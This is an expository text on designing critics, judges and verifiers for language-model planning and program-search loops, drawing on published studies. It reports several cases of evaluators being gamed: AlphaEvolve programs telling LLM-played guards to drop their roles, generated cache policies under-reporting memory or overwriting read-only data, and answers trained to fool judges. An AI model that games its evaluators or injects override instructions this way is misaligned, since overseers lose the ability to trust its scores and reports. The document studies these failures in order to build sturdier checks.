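Guan and colleagues observed this when they tested GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, as a critic of robot behaviour. They collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks and built 114 test cases from them. In the bad videos, the robot reached its goal in an undesirable way. In most of the videos, a person imitated the robot with a grabber tool, which was safer and quicker than using a real robot.

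GPT-4V identified 69% of the faults that human annotators had listed, which is useful for a critic given no list of rules. But only 62% of its criticisms were valid. Among 262 criticisms, Guan and colleagues counted 116 cases in which GPT-4V described something that had not happened in the video.

It also criticised nearly every good video, passing only 6.1% of them compared with 7.0% of the bad ones. Using it as a veto would therefore have rejected almost every video without raising the proportion of good ones. Even if every draft were good, a ten-round loop with this veto would return nothing about half the time, assuming independent verdicts. Guan and colleagues also conclude that a system can't rely on the critic's silence or criticism to decide when to stop.

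Most of the mistakes were about what had happened in the videos rather than what people would mind. When GPT-4 read a written account of each bad video, it found the undesirable step in 110 of the 114 cases. The accounts made this easier because their writers had already picked out the important events. Guan and colleagues then had people check whether each event GPT-4V criticized had occurred, and told the model which had not. After this correction, it passed 98.2% of the good videos and 21.9% of the bad ones, and 98% of its remaining criticisms were valid.

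That is a large improvement, but it depends on perfect information about events. In a working system, that information would have to come from sensors or specialised vision programs, which make errors. Even with perfect information, more than a fifth of the bad videos still passed.

GPT-4V was better at comparing videos than at judging them individually. Shown a good and a bad video of the same task, it preferred the good one 95.6% of the time. A designer could therefore have the soft critic choose among several plans that have all passed the hard critics, so that it cannot reject every plan. However, when both videos were good or both were bad, GPT-4V invented a flaw in one and called the other perfect, so a plan could win such a comparison without being good.

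In a small trial with a real robot arm, the critic correctly complained that the arm had dripped pasta sauce on the counter while moving a spoon from a jar to a bowl, but it did not identify the cause. The arm needed to wait for the sauce to drip back into the jar. The proposer instead moved the spoon immediately along a different path. GPT-4V identified the cause in 69% of its valid criticisms.

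### Stand-ins for human observers

A soft critic can also predict how people would see a plan. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked GPT-4 to judge robot behaviour as a human observer would. In one of their 20 situations, a robot may carry a block to a place on its left or its right. It picks up the block and takes one step left. GPT-4 was asked whether this is "legible", meaning that an observer could tell where the robot is going.

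GPT-4's answers closely matched those of 100 human participants. Verma and colleagues then added a sentence to each situation saying that the observer could not see the robot, and allowed "Can't say" as an answer. GPT-4 got 1 of the 20 right. In a separate test, 20 people watched a video of the first situation with the robot blurred out, and 75% correctly chose "Can't say". A version of GPT-4 that could process images replied that it could not see the robot in the blurred video, but still answered the legibility question incorrectly.

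They also found that GPT-4 changed its answers when they repeated a question ten times. This is weaker evidence because the published chart comes from the highest temperature setting, which makes the output as random as possible.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite both this study and the video study in support of language models as soft critics. The studies do support their modest claim that language models can help simulate some aspects of the role. But GPT-4 did well as a stand-in for a typical observer and badly when the answer depended on one unusual fact, as user preferences often do. Most visitors to New Orleans could take a taxi or drive back from the clubs, but the traveller in the example can do neither within her budget.

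Both studies used older models, and current ones would probably do better on the same questions. The figures are still a reason to test a style critic on unusual users before relying on it.

### The essay-editing experiment

A critic that judges ordinary drafts well may judge worse once a proposer starts revising to satisfy it. Pan and colleagues tested this on personal essays for college applications, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No program can check whether an essay is moving or original, so they paid people to grade every draft.

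The experiment started with 23 essays by human applicants. One copy of the language model, acting as the judge, marked each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall mark, and wrote comments. A second copy, acting as the author, rewrote the essay in response. After five rounds there were six versions of each essay, including the original. Both copies used the same human-written rubric, and neither prompt mentioned that the other party was a language model.

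Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. The judge and the author each saw either one or three, giving four combinations. Each model edited all 23 essays under each combination, for 92 runs in total.

The human graders used the same rubric. All 23 were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three people graded each version, and nobody graded two versions from the same run. Pan and colleagues added an "offline" judge, another copy of the model that likewise received only one version at a time and whose marks never reached the author.

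With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout. GPT-3.5 could therefore score a single essay roughly as people did, and it inflated scores only when it took part in the exchange.

The human graders agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving. This criterion, conventions, comes closest of the four to having definite rules. On the other three, human marks levelled off after the first rewrite or fell in the later rounds.

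#### What the edits looked like

One published run is about a student who founds a choral speaking team and discovers that few members come to practice. In the first rewrite, GPT-3.5 mostly swapped phrases for synonyms and tightened sentences. The judge raised its marks for details from 5 to 8 and for style from 5 to 7, then prompted for deeper reflection on what the experience meant.

The original ends with an offhand remark that the team came in the top three. The author added two sentences after it about trust, inspiration and "an environment of motivation and collaboration". The depth score rose from 7 to 9. Many readers would prefer the original ending.

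In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered its mark for details from 9 to 7 and asked for more specifics. If the loop had stopped at the first essay to score 9 for both depth and details, it would have ended a round earlier with the same text.

#### Shared history and model size

The judge's marks clearly diverged from the human ones when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Whether they saw the same number of rounds mattered more than how many they saw.

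Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model with the same history misread the rubric in the same way, so the author drifts towards essays that both copies overrate. A simpler explanation, that the judge gives the author higher scores for following its advice, can't fully explain the gap, because the judge saw at least one earlier round in every setting, including those without a significant gap.

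GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Its marks were still higher than the human ones, but the human marks also rose in the later rounds. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence that the problem fades as models improve.

The easiest lesson to apply when designing a soft critic is to show it only the current draft. The experiment only partly supports this. The offline judge stayed accurate, but Pan and colleagues never let it send feedback to the author, so the author was not revising in response to its judgments. They also never paired two different models. The sample was 23 essays, so a gap that is not statistically significant may still exist but be small.

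### Later results

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system that improved its own prompts. One of its judges rated how well an agent explained its decisions, and gave high marks to explanations that used certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those words. The scores rose although the preamble added no meaning.

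The same system also shows the risk of testing a judge on too few examples. Its developers adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge agreed with human labels 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) measured the effect on primary-school mathematics, where every answer is right or wrong. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered questions and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge passed 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou trained the model on the true answers instead, the judge's pass rate did not inflate.

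This is a harsher test than back-prompting because training changes the model itself. Zhou also kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without written reasoning. But a similar gap appeared without any training, in code and competition mathematics, when the system generated several answers and kept the one the judge rated highest. This setup is much closer to an LLM-Modulo loop.

The results also show that the problem is small when a model already answers most questions correctly, because a judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. With written reasoning, Qwen3-4B answered 84% of questions correctly before training, and the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 percentage points afterwards. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where it started at 89%, the judge slightly understated its accuracy. This may help explain why GPT-4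 did better than GPT-3.5 on the essays, though an essay is not simply right or wrong.

Zhou found an effective remedy for questions with a single answer. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. When the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, it still accepted 71.9%. The remedy works by comparing two answers, so it is hard to apply to plans, because many plans may be valid, and even harder to apply to essays.

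### Why more judges may not help

If one judge is unreliable, a designer might use several and take a majority vote. This works when the judges make different mistakes. If most of them tend to accept the same wrong answer, the vote makes its acceptance nearly certain rather than just likely.

Iyengar gives the exact condition. *T*ₖ is the chance that a majority of *k* verdicts accepts a correct answer, and *F*ₖ is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the proposer is right with probability *p*, the precision ceiling from repeated sampling becomes

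*pT*ₖ / (*pT*ₖ + (1 − *p*)*F*ₖ)

For a given *p*, this depends only on the ratio *F*ₖ/*T*ₖ and falls as the ratio rises. So *k* verdicts give lower precision than one exactly when

*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁

In words, voting hurts when it multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by more than it multiplies the acceptance of correct ones.

Take 100 correct plans and 100 wrong ones. Each correct plan convinces 90% of judges. Of the wrong plans, 60 are obviously bad and convince nobody, while 40 are plausible. The result depends on how many judges a plausible wrong plan convinces:

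| | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted | 90 | 97.2 | 100 |
| Wrong plans accepted, if plausible ones convince 75% of judges | 30 | 33.8 | 40 |
| Precision | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Wrong plans accepted, if plausible ones convince 40% of judges | 16 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Precision | 85% | 87% | 100% |

In the first case, a large panel multiplies wrong acceptances by 1.33 and correct ones by only 1.11, so precision falls. In the second, most judges reject the plausible but wrong plans and outvote the minority that accepts them.

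Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The share would have been about 15% if each judge had accepted about half of the wrong answers independently of the others.

Replacing one verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The rate for wrong answers rose more in proportion, so the condition holds. Nine verdicts lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely moved. The share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, so the money spent on extra verdicts was mostly wasted on these problems.

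On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, the system solved 4.8 percentage points more of the questions.

Requiring unanimity is stricter than taking a majority, and it is what happens in an LLM-Modulo loop if every soft critic has a veto. Zhou tried it with judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Before the answering model's training, all three accepted 44% of its wrong answers, although independent judges with the same individual rates would have agreed on only 24%. After training they accepted 55%, and independent judges would have accepted 47%. (These figures come from the most favourable of three runs. The average after training was 65%.)

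By then, most of the failure came from each judge having become easier to fool, including the two that took no part in the training, and no longer from the judges agreeing more often than chance. The model had learned to write wrong answers that fooled the judge used in training, and these answers fooled the other judges too. The panel accepted about 64% of correct answers, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

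As with a single critic, the designer has to test a panel of judges on the proposer's own outputs to find out which side of Iyengar's condition it falls on. The number of judges and who made them are not enough to tell. For mathematics, an answer key can provide the labels for this test, but for a travel plan or an essay, people have to provide them.

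## Program search and verified code: what long loops do to automatic evaluators

When an ordinary program can score every candidate, a loop needs no judges or human labels and can run for thousands of rounds instead of ten. In program search, for example, a language model writes a program, and an *evaluator* acts as the critic, running the program and returning a numerical score instead of a verdict. The model then receives the best programs so far as examples for writing the next one.

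In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. It also sometimes got its score by exploiting errors in the evaluator, and Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier strongly affects what the search finds.

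### Keeping the highest score

An LLM-Modulo loop stops at the first plan that passes, so a good early plan protects the user from any exploit that a later round might have produced. Program search continues and keeps whatever scores highest, so an exploit that outscores every legitimate program will replace them whenever it appears. The search will then use the exploit as an example for later programs.

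If one candidate in 1,000 contains such an exploit, the chance that at least one candidate contains it is 1% among 10 independent candidates and 92% among 2,500.

AlphaEvolve usually examines far more candidates than the language model writes. For most of the mathematical problems, the model wrote a program that searches for a solution within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, rather than the solution itself. One program can try millions of candidates. The search may therefore produce a candidate that exploits an error in the evaluator, even if the language model never writes anything aimed at that error.

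### An impossible score

The clearest case comes from the first problem the project attempted, which asks how well a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. For a non-negative function *f*, the score is

min over 0 ≤ *t* ≤ 1 of ∫ *f*(*x*) *f*(*x* + *t*) d*x*, divided by (∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*)²

The first integral measures the overlap between *f* and a copy of itself shifted by *t*, and only the worst shift counts. Dividing by the square of the total area means making *f* taller doesn't help. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score is between 0.37 and 0.411, so any score above 0.411 must be an error.

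AlphaEvolve could propose any function. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and nothing checked that the estimates were close to the true values. Georgiev and colleagues report that the search always found a highly irregular function for which the estimates were badly wrong, so it got an impossibly high score.

A simpler, invented function shows how sampling can go wrong. Suppose the evaluator computes every integral exactly but tests only shifts from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A function that equals 1 on an interval of length 2, and 0 elsewhere, scores 0.25. If the function instead equals 1 only on 200 thin slices of that interval, each 0.001 wide and spaced 0.01 apart, the shifted slices line up with the originals at every shift the evaluator tests. The reported score is then 2.5, about six times the proven maximum. At a shift of 0.005, the shifted slices don't overlap the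 originals at all, so the true score is zero.

Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step size, a restriction that had worked well on similar problems. The same restriction would also fix the invented example. If *f* is constant on each step of width 0.01, its overlap changes linearly between consecutive multiples of 0.01. The smallest overlap then always occurs at a shift that the evaluator tests, so the same 101 tests are sufficient once the proposer can submit only these functions.

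### Fast evaluators and accurate ones

A long loop runs the evaluator many times, which makes a quick approximate one tempting. In another problem, the evaluator had to find the last point at which a function changes sign. Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast version they call leaky, which used rounded decimal numbers, and a slower, more reliable version that used exact fractions.

For a problem about polynomials, each candidate was sampled at relatively few points during the search, and the finished results were then checked at more points. This reduces the computation needed during the search, but if the later check fails, the whole search may have been wasted.

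An approximate evaluator can also be safe if all its errors count against the candidate, as with the budget critic that rounds every price up. One problem asks for the largest solid "sofa" that can get through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Georgiev and colleagues divided the space into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout, so they could underestimate a sofa's volume but never overestimate it. By this count the best sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, although they estimate the true figure at 1.84.

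### Correct scores on too few cases

The evaluator in the overlap problem was unsound because it reported incorrect scores for the functions. The evaluator for a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem scored correctly but tested only some of the cases. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an *n* × *n* grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square.

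The prompt specified a method that works for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that used the fewest possible tiles for all the perfect squares. On other grid sizes, the published program only sometimes reached the minimum. The method that works for perfect squares differs slightly from the best general one, and programs earned no extra score for using the general one.

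The Olympiad question is about a grid with 2,025 squares on each side. Since 2,025 is a perfect square (45²), the program answers that question correctly, but it doesn't do everything the prompt asked for.

Testing larger cases doesn't always show whether an improvement holds in general. In a problem about sums and products of sets of numbers, AlphaEvolve's results at primes near a billion were slightly better than the known rate of growth would suggest. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the limited size of the numbers and would become negligible as they grew.

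An unexpected result is not always an exploit. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's answer differed from the one Georgiev and colleagues expected. When they inspected its polynomials, they found that they had overlooked a condition of the problem, that the roots must add up to zero. This led them to propose two new inequalities, and another mathematician later proved both.

### Language models inside the evaluator

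Georgiev and colleagues also tried a logic puzzle in which the evaluator used language models. Three guards stand before three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asks the questions, and the program's score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

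Choosing a door at random wins $70 on average. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would win $110 every time against guards who follow their rules. But cheap language models played the guards, and they often answered its convoluted questions incorrectly, so the strategy averaged only $83.

Rewording the questions raised the average to $94. The programs then told the guard models to abandon their roles and answer truthfully, and the average rose to $110. The evaluator did not check that each guard followed its rule. A real liar would have ignored the instruction, and the winning program would have opened the wrong door.

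The evaluator scored the correct strategy too low and rewarded an exploit, and the two errors were connected. If it had given the correct strategy its full $110, manipulating the guards would not have raised the score. False rejections are usually safer than false acceptances, but in a search that keeps improving its score, they can let an exploit score higher than a correct solution.

A similar problem arose in a game where programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could send simple questions to a cheap language model with access to the function. The best programs soon relied on questions that led the model to reveal it. Georgiev and colleagues stopped the leak by restricting the model to yes-or-no answers, but many of its answers were still wrong.

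### Caches that report their own memory use

In an experiment in *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), the evaluator relied on a number that the candidate supplied, whereas the evaluators in the cases so far computed the score themselves.

A cache is a small, fast store of recently used data. When it is full, an eviction policy decides what to discard. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote fifty policies in a loop. A simulator compared each one with FIFO, which discards whatever arrived first, on ten recorded workloads.

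A policy may store metadata about each item, such as its last access time, and this metadata also takes up memory. The simulator requires the policy to declare how many bytes of metadata it uses per item, and relies on that figure to decide whether another item fits. The policies declared 16 bytes but used up to 40, so the cache held more than its capacity allowed and found the requested data more often than it should have. The resulting policies appeared to be 3% to 5.1% better than FIFO.

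The 24 missing bytes matter more when items are small. A cache of one million bytes would admit 8,620 100-byte items instead of 7,142, or 21% more. With 4,096-byte items, it would admit only 0.6% more. Dwivedula and colleagues attribute only part of the apparent gain to the under-reporting.

The paper is not entirely consistent about how many policies contained the error. The appendix describes it in all fifty, and the main text in "several", including the best. According to the main text, the best policy beat FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66% after the researchers corrected the error by hand. The two ranges probably don't measure the same thing, so they can't show how much the error affected the results.

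They call this reward hacking, but it may not have been deliberate. A model that left out the update to the figure by mistake would have produced the same policy. The loop would then have favoured that policy over an equally good one that kept the figure accurate, because a cache that holds more items usually scores better.

Dwivedula and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Code, an agent that can read the simulator's code and run its own tests. Several of its ten policies, including the best, broke the simulator's rules by overwriting read-only data, though none under-reported its memory use. The second-best policy had a memory fault in its function for deleting a particular item, but it passed because the evaluator never called that function. In software repair, a carelessly written patch can pass a generated test in much the same way.

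The stronger proposer thus avoided one unchecked requirement and broke others. Its policies also scored better, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The appendix gives improvements of 36.4% to 46.8% over FIFO, while the main text gives 0.2% to 23% for the best policy.

### Measurements outside the score

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search began with an existing design and tried about 2,500 others, scoring each by a weighted error rate on validation data. That score left out jailbreaks (prompts disguised to get past safeguards) and long, harmless prompts.

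They advise anyone running such a search to track measurements that the search doesn't optimise. Their own routine was to run a short search, check those measurements, work out why they lagged behind the score, and repair the evaluator before running a longer search.

Their published test results show why this is useful:

| | Starting design | Design from early in the search | Design from the end of the search |
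|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted test error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.88% | 7.79% | 4.76% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.40% | 42.28% | 11.28% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks missed | 43.39% | 28.07% | 27.61% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.11% | 1.72% |

The overall error fell, mostly because the new designs could find attacks in long prompts. The last three rows cover the kinds of data that the score left out. The final design did better than the starting one on newly generated jailbreaks, but it missed nearly five times as many known ones and flagged more harmless prompts. The overall error rate doesn't show these changes, though some of them may reflect where each probe's cut-off fell rather than its design.

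The improvement on the test data was also smaller than the improvement in the optimised score. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to random variation. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, and a search that keeps the highest scores will tend to keep lucky ones.

This effect grows with the length of the search. Suppose all the designs are equally good and their scores vary randomly around the true value. The best of ten scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 2,500 about 3.5. This happens even though the evaluator has no missing requirement and is right on average. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by training each design several times with different random numbers. Averaging four independent runs, for example, would halve the standard deviation.

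In a separate search for prompts that would get past a model's safeguards, the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. Some prompts therefore scored well only because they crashed the server. This largely stopped once a missing response counted as a failure.

### A proof of the wrong property

An evaluator can test only a limited number of cases, however long the search runs, while a formal proof can cover all of them. In one project, AlphaEvolve constructed sets of points with certain geometric properties, and the evaluator measured them for many prime numbers. Deep Think, another Google system, then derived a formula for the size of the sets and wrote a proof of it. In one case, a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. This worked only for a fairly elementary proof, and Georgiev and colleagues had to check by hand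 the proofs for the sets in four and five dimensions.

Program verifiers bring the same kind of certainty to code. For example, the programming language Dafny has a built-in verifier. The programmer specifies which inputs are allowed (preconditions) and what must be true of the result (postconditions). Dafny then tries to prove that the postconditions hold for every allowed input.

This method is supposed to return the price of the cheapest room in a list:

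```
method Cheapest(prices: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |prices| > 0
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |prices| ==> prices[i] >= 0
  ensures  forall i :: 0 <= i < |prices| ==> r <= prices[i]
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The two `requires` lines require the list to contain at least one price and no negative prices. The `ensures` line requires the result to be no higher than any price in the list. The method always returns 0, whatever the list contains. Dafny correctly accepts it, because 0 is never higher than a non-negative price. But a budget critic that used this method would treat every hotel as free.

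The postcondition doesn't require the result to be one of the listed prices. With the extra line `ensures r in prices`, Dafny would reject the program, since 0 may not be in the list. The lowest price is the only result that satisfies both postconditions.

When the postcondition is weak, the easiest program to verify is often one that does no work, so a back-prompting loop may well favor the useless program. A useful program goes through the list and stores the lowest price so far. To verify it, Dafny needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass through it. The model might need several attempts to write a suitable one, with critiques about the proof after each failure. The program that returns 0 has no loop and needs no invariant, so it passes at once.

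Preconditions can cause the same problem. If the second `requires` line required every price to be both below 50 and above 100, no list could meet the preconditions. Dafny would then accept any postcondition, because no allowed input could make it fail.

The designer also has to protect the specification from the proposer. A model that can edit the whole file can get a failing program accepted by deleting the postcondition it fails. Dafny's `assume` statement, which programmers use while a proof is unfinished, makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, so the proposer could use it to assume whatever it was supposed to prove. The designer can prevent both by restoring the original specification before each check and rejecting any program that contains an unproved assumption.

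### A weak specification or a faulty checker

In the example, Dafny is a sound critic for the property in the file, but that property is too weak. A verifier can also have a bug that makes it accept a program that lacks the stated property. Dwivedula and colleagues cite work by Shachnai and colleagues (2024) on repairing unsound parts of the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks whether certain small programs are safe for the kernel to run.

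The two problems need different remedies. A second, independently written verifier would probably reject a program that passed only because of a bug in the first. It would still accept the program that returns 0, as would any correct verifier. A stronger postcondition would rule out that program but would help little if the verifier accepts false proofs.

After their cache experiments, Dwivedula and colleagues built Vulcan, a system with a deliberately limited specification. The language model writes only a function that scores each item in the cache, and the policy discards the item with the lowest score. Code written by people handles memory and everything else, so the model's code no longer has any memory use to report.

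The model has to write this function in Anvil, a small language without pointers, memory allocation, recursion or unlimited loops. Every valid Anvil program therefore finishes and uses memory safely, which rules out the memory fault that the evaluator had missed in the agent's second-best policy.

A function that gives every item the same score also has these properties, but it would be useless as an eviction policy. The word "verifiable" in the paper's title refers to safe execution, and a policy's quality still depends on its score on recorded workloads. For some workloads, the best Vulcan policies halved the miss ratio (the share of requests the cache could not serve) compared with existing policies.

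Tighter restrictions could have prevented such gains. In an earlier trial, a standard policy picked eight items, and the language model could only choose which of them to discard. None of the resulting policies had a safety fault. But when the standard policy was LRU, which discards the item that has gone unused the longest, the best of them reduced misses relative to FIFO by 0.05% to 7.76%, only slightly more than the 0.04% to 7.53% reduction from LRU alone.

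## How much the critics must cover before a soundness claim holds

Vulcan's designers can promise safe programs, whichever language model writes them, but not good caches. A soundness claim has to name the properties it covers, and it also has to state how far it depends on the proposer. If *C* is again the set of outputs that the critics accept and *I* the set that fits the user's intent, a designer can make one of three claims:

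- The *unconditional claim* is *C* ⊆ *I*. Everything the critics could accept is something the user wants, whoever proposes it.
- The *proposer-specific claim* is *C* ∩ *R* ⊆ *I*, where *R* is the set of outputs that this proposer can reach within the allowed rounds. The critics may be willing to accept some bad outputs, but this proposer never writes them.
- The *statistical claim* is that at most a small, stated share of the accepted outputs lies outside *I*.

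### Claims that hold for any proposer

A designer has to justify the unconditional claim using only the critics, the data and the domain model. Successful runs can't prove it, and a single bad output that the critics would accept refutes it, even if no model has ever produced that output. For example, the claim fails for the calendar critic that ignores requests for the earliest slot, no matter how often GPT-4o happens to pick the right time.

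In return, the soundness claim still holds if the designer replaces the proposer, triples the number of rounds or rewrites the prompt. It probably holds for the Trip Planning task, where the critics appear to accept only the one correct itinerary.

### Claims about what one proposer can reach

No critic in the jazz example tests whether the itinerary books two rooms for the same night. The claim that this check can safely be left out is proposer-specific, since it relies on a language model being unlikely to write such a plan. It is hard to defend because it requires knowing what is in *R*.

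A language model that samples its words at random has at least a tiny chance of producing almost any text. Taken literally, *R* then contains nearly every text, and the claim is no weaker than the unconditional one. If the designer leaves out of *R* the texts the model is very unlikely to write, the claim becomes statistical.

*R* is much smaller at temperature 0, which Gundawar and colleagues used throughout their scheduling tests. Each problem then leads to roughly one chain of drafts, so 1,000 calendar problems with ten rounds each produce at most 10,000 drafts. A reviewer could read all of these, but the next user's request would start a new chain that nobody has read.

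The claim is most useful when something other than the model's habits limits *R*. If the system restricts the proposer to a fixed list of rooms, all near the clubs, no draft can put the traveller 60 km away.

If only the system's usual behavior limits the reachable set *R*, ordinary improvements can invalidate the soundness claim. Suppose the designer changes the system and the reachable set becomes *R*′. The old evidence covers the outputs in both sets, but nobody has examined the outputs that are only in *R*′.

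Allowing more rounds produces more outputs that pass the critics. On the 200 Trip Planning problems with ten cities, GPT-4o solved none on a single attempt and six within ten rounds. Changing the prompts has the same effect. GPT-4o-mini's calendar score after ten rounds rose from 61.6% to 68.5% when Gundawar and colleagues added "Think step-by-step" to the prompt, and to 87.4% when they instead asked for several schedules at a time and followed up each one. Showing the model more of its earlier rejected schedules also helped, though the benefit levelled off after about ten. These gains also mean that the critics accepted schedules the proposer had not found before. Gundawar and colleagues did not check whether the critics should have rejected any of them.

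More worryingly, richer feedback can help a model find exploits that its independent attempts don't reveal. In the checklist experiment by McKee-Reid and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini sometimes found the exploit with feedback, but an engineer who had studied only its independent attempts would have concluded that it couldn't. Stronger models found the exploit far more often, so switching to a better proposer can also invalidate a soundness claim.

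### Auditing accepted outputs

The statistical claim needs no description of *R*. Suppose an operator picks 300 accepted itineraries at random, and reviewers who know what the travellers wanted find nothing wrong with any of them. If a share *q* of all accepted itineraries were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be

(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰

For *q* = 1% this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. An audit this clean would therefore happen less than 5% of the time if the failure rate were 1% or more, and the operator can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. (The 95% describes how reliable the method is. It is not the probability that this particular system is below 1%.)

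One wrong itinerary among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%. The operator would need about 3,000 itineraries without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%. If the reviewers notice only 80% of wrong itineraries, a clean audit of 300 supports a bound of about 1.2%.

#### What to sample

The 300 itineraries have to be ones that the loop accepted after the usual feedback, because first drafts leave out errors that arise only in response to critiques, such as the jazz lover's room outside the city.

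An operator who skips the audit and instead calculates the result from separate measurements of the proposer and the critics can get the wrong answer. Iyengar used average error rates for language-model judges to predict that nine verdicts per answer instead of one would add 10 percentage points to the success rate on graduate-level science questions. The actual gain was about half that. The judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question, which the averages did not reflect.

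The itineraries should also answer 300 different requests, drawn at random from those the system gets. If the audit used ten itineraries for each of 30 requests, the ten for any one request might all be right or all be wrong. The audit would then provide only 30 independent observations, and its bound would be about 9.5%. Differences between tasks can be large. When Iyengar split 140 programming problems at random into two halves, the true success rates of the halves differed by up to 3 to 8 points.

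#### Why the round matters

Accepted outputs tend to get worse in later rounds because the easy tasks pass early. If 270 of the 300 itineraries came from round 1 and 30 from later rounds, an audit that finds no errors bounds the overall error rate at 1%, but the late-round rate at only 9.5%. This matters most to an operator considering more rounds, since all the extra answers will come from late rounds.

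A separate 1% bound for each of ten rounds requires 300 clean itineraries per round, or about 530 per round if all ten bounds must hold at once with 95% confidence. Few teams would check that many, but they could divide the rounds into two or three groups and sample more heavily from the late rounds.

#### When to repeat the audit

A new proposer requires a new sample, because the same critics can miss far more of one model's mistakes than of another's. New critics, a new prompt, a higher round limit or a different mix of customers also require one. If the reviewers find a failure and the designer adds a critic to prevent it, the old sample of 300 can't be used to certify the repaired system, because the critics have now been fitted to it.

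An audit also counts all failures equally. A 1% failure rate may be fine if the typical failure is a dull restaurant, but unacceptable if it is a missed insulin delivery.

### Plans that work under an uncertain domain model

An audit needs a system that is already producing plans, but a designer who is unsure of the domain model can still assess a single plan before anyone carries it out. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, start from the observation that experts who can't complete a model can often point out where it may be incomplete.

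In one of their examples, a robot picks up light and heavy balls, and the modeller suspects a gripper fault that would let it lift only light ones. So she marks "the ball is light" as a *possible* precondition of the pick-up action. She can also mark possible effects, and give each possible precondition or effect a probability, which is ½ by default.

Each marked item is either real or not, so *K* items give 2ᴷ complete versions of the domain model, called completions. A plan's *robustness* is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches the goal. When all completions are equally likely, robustness is the share of completions in which the plan reaches the goal.

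This uncertainty differs from bad luck. If the gripper is faulty, it will fail on every heavy ball, so trying again doesn't help.

#### Three uncertain items and eight completions

Nguyen and colleagues work through an example in abstract symbols, which could describe a robot that has to open a door. The robot is at the door and the power is off. Its plan is to press a button and then pull an emergency handle. The modeller is unsure whether the button needs power, whether the handle opens the door, and whether pulling the handle cuts the power.

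The last item makes no difference, because the power is already off. Each row below therefore stands for two of the eight completions:

| Button needs power | Handle opens the door | What happens | Probability, all items at ½ | Probability if the button needs power with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The button does nothing; the handle opens the door | 2/8 | 0.45 |
| Yes | No | The door stays shut | 2/8 | 0.45 |
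| No | Yes | The button opens the door | 2/8 | 0.05 |
| No | No | The button opens the door | 2/8 | 0.05 |

The plan works in six of the eight completions, so its robustness is 3/4. If the modeller assigns a probability of 0.9 to the button needing power, robustness falls to 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.55.

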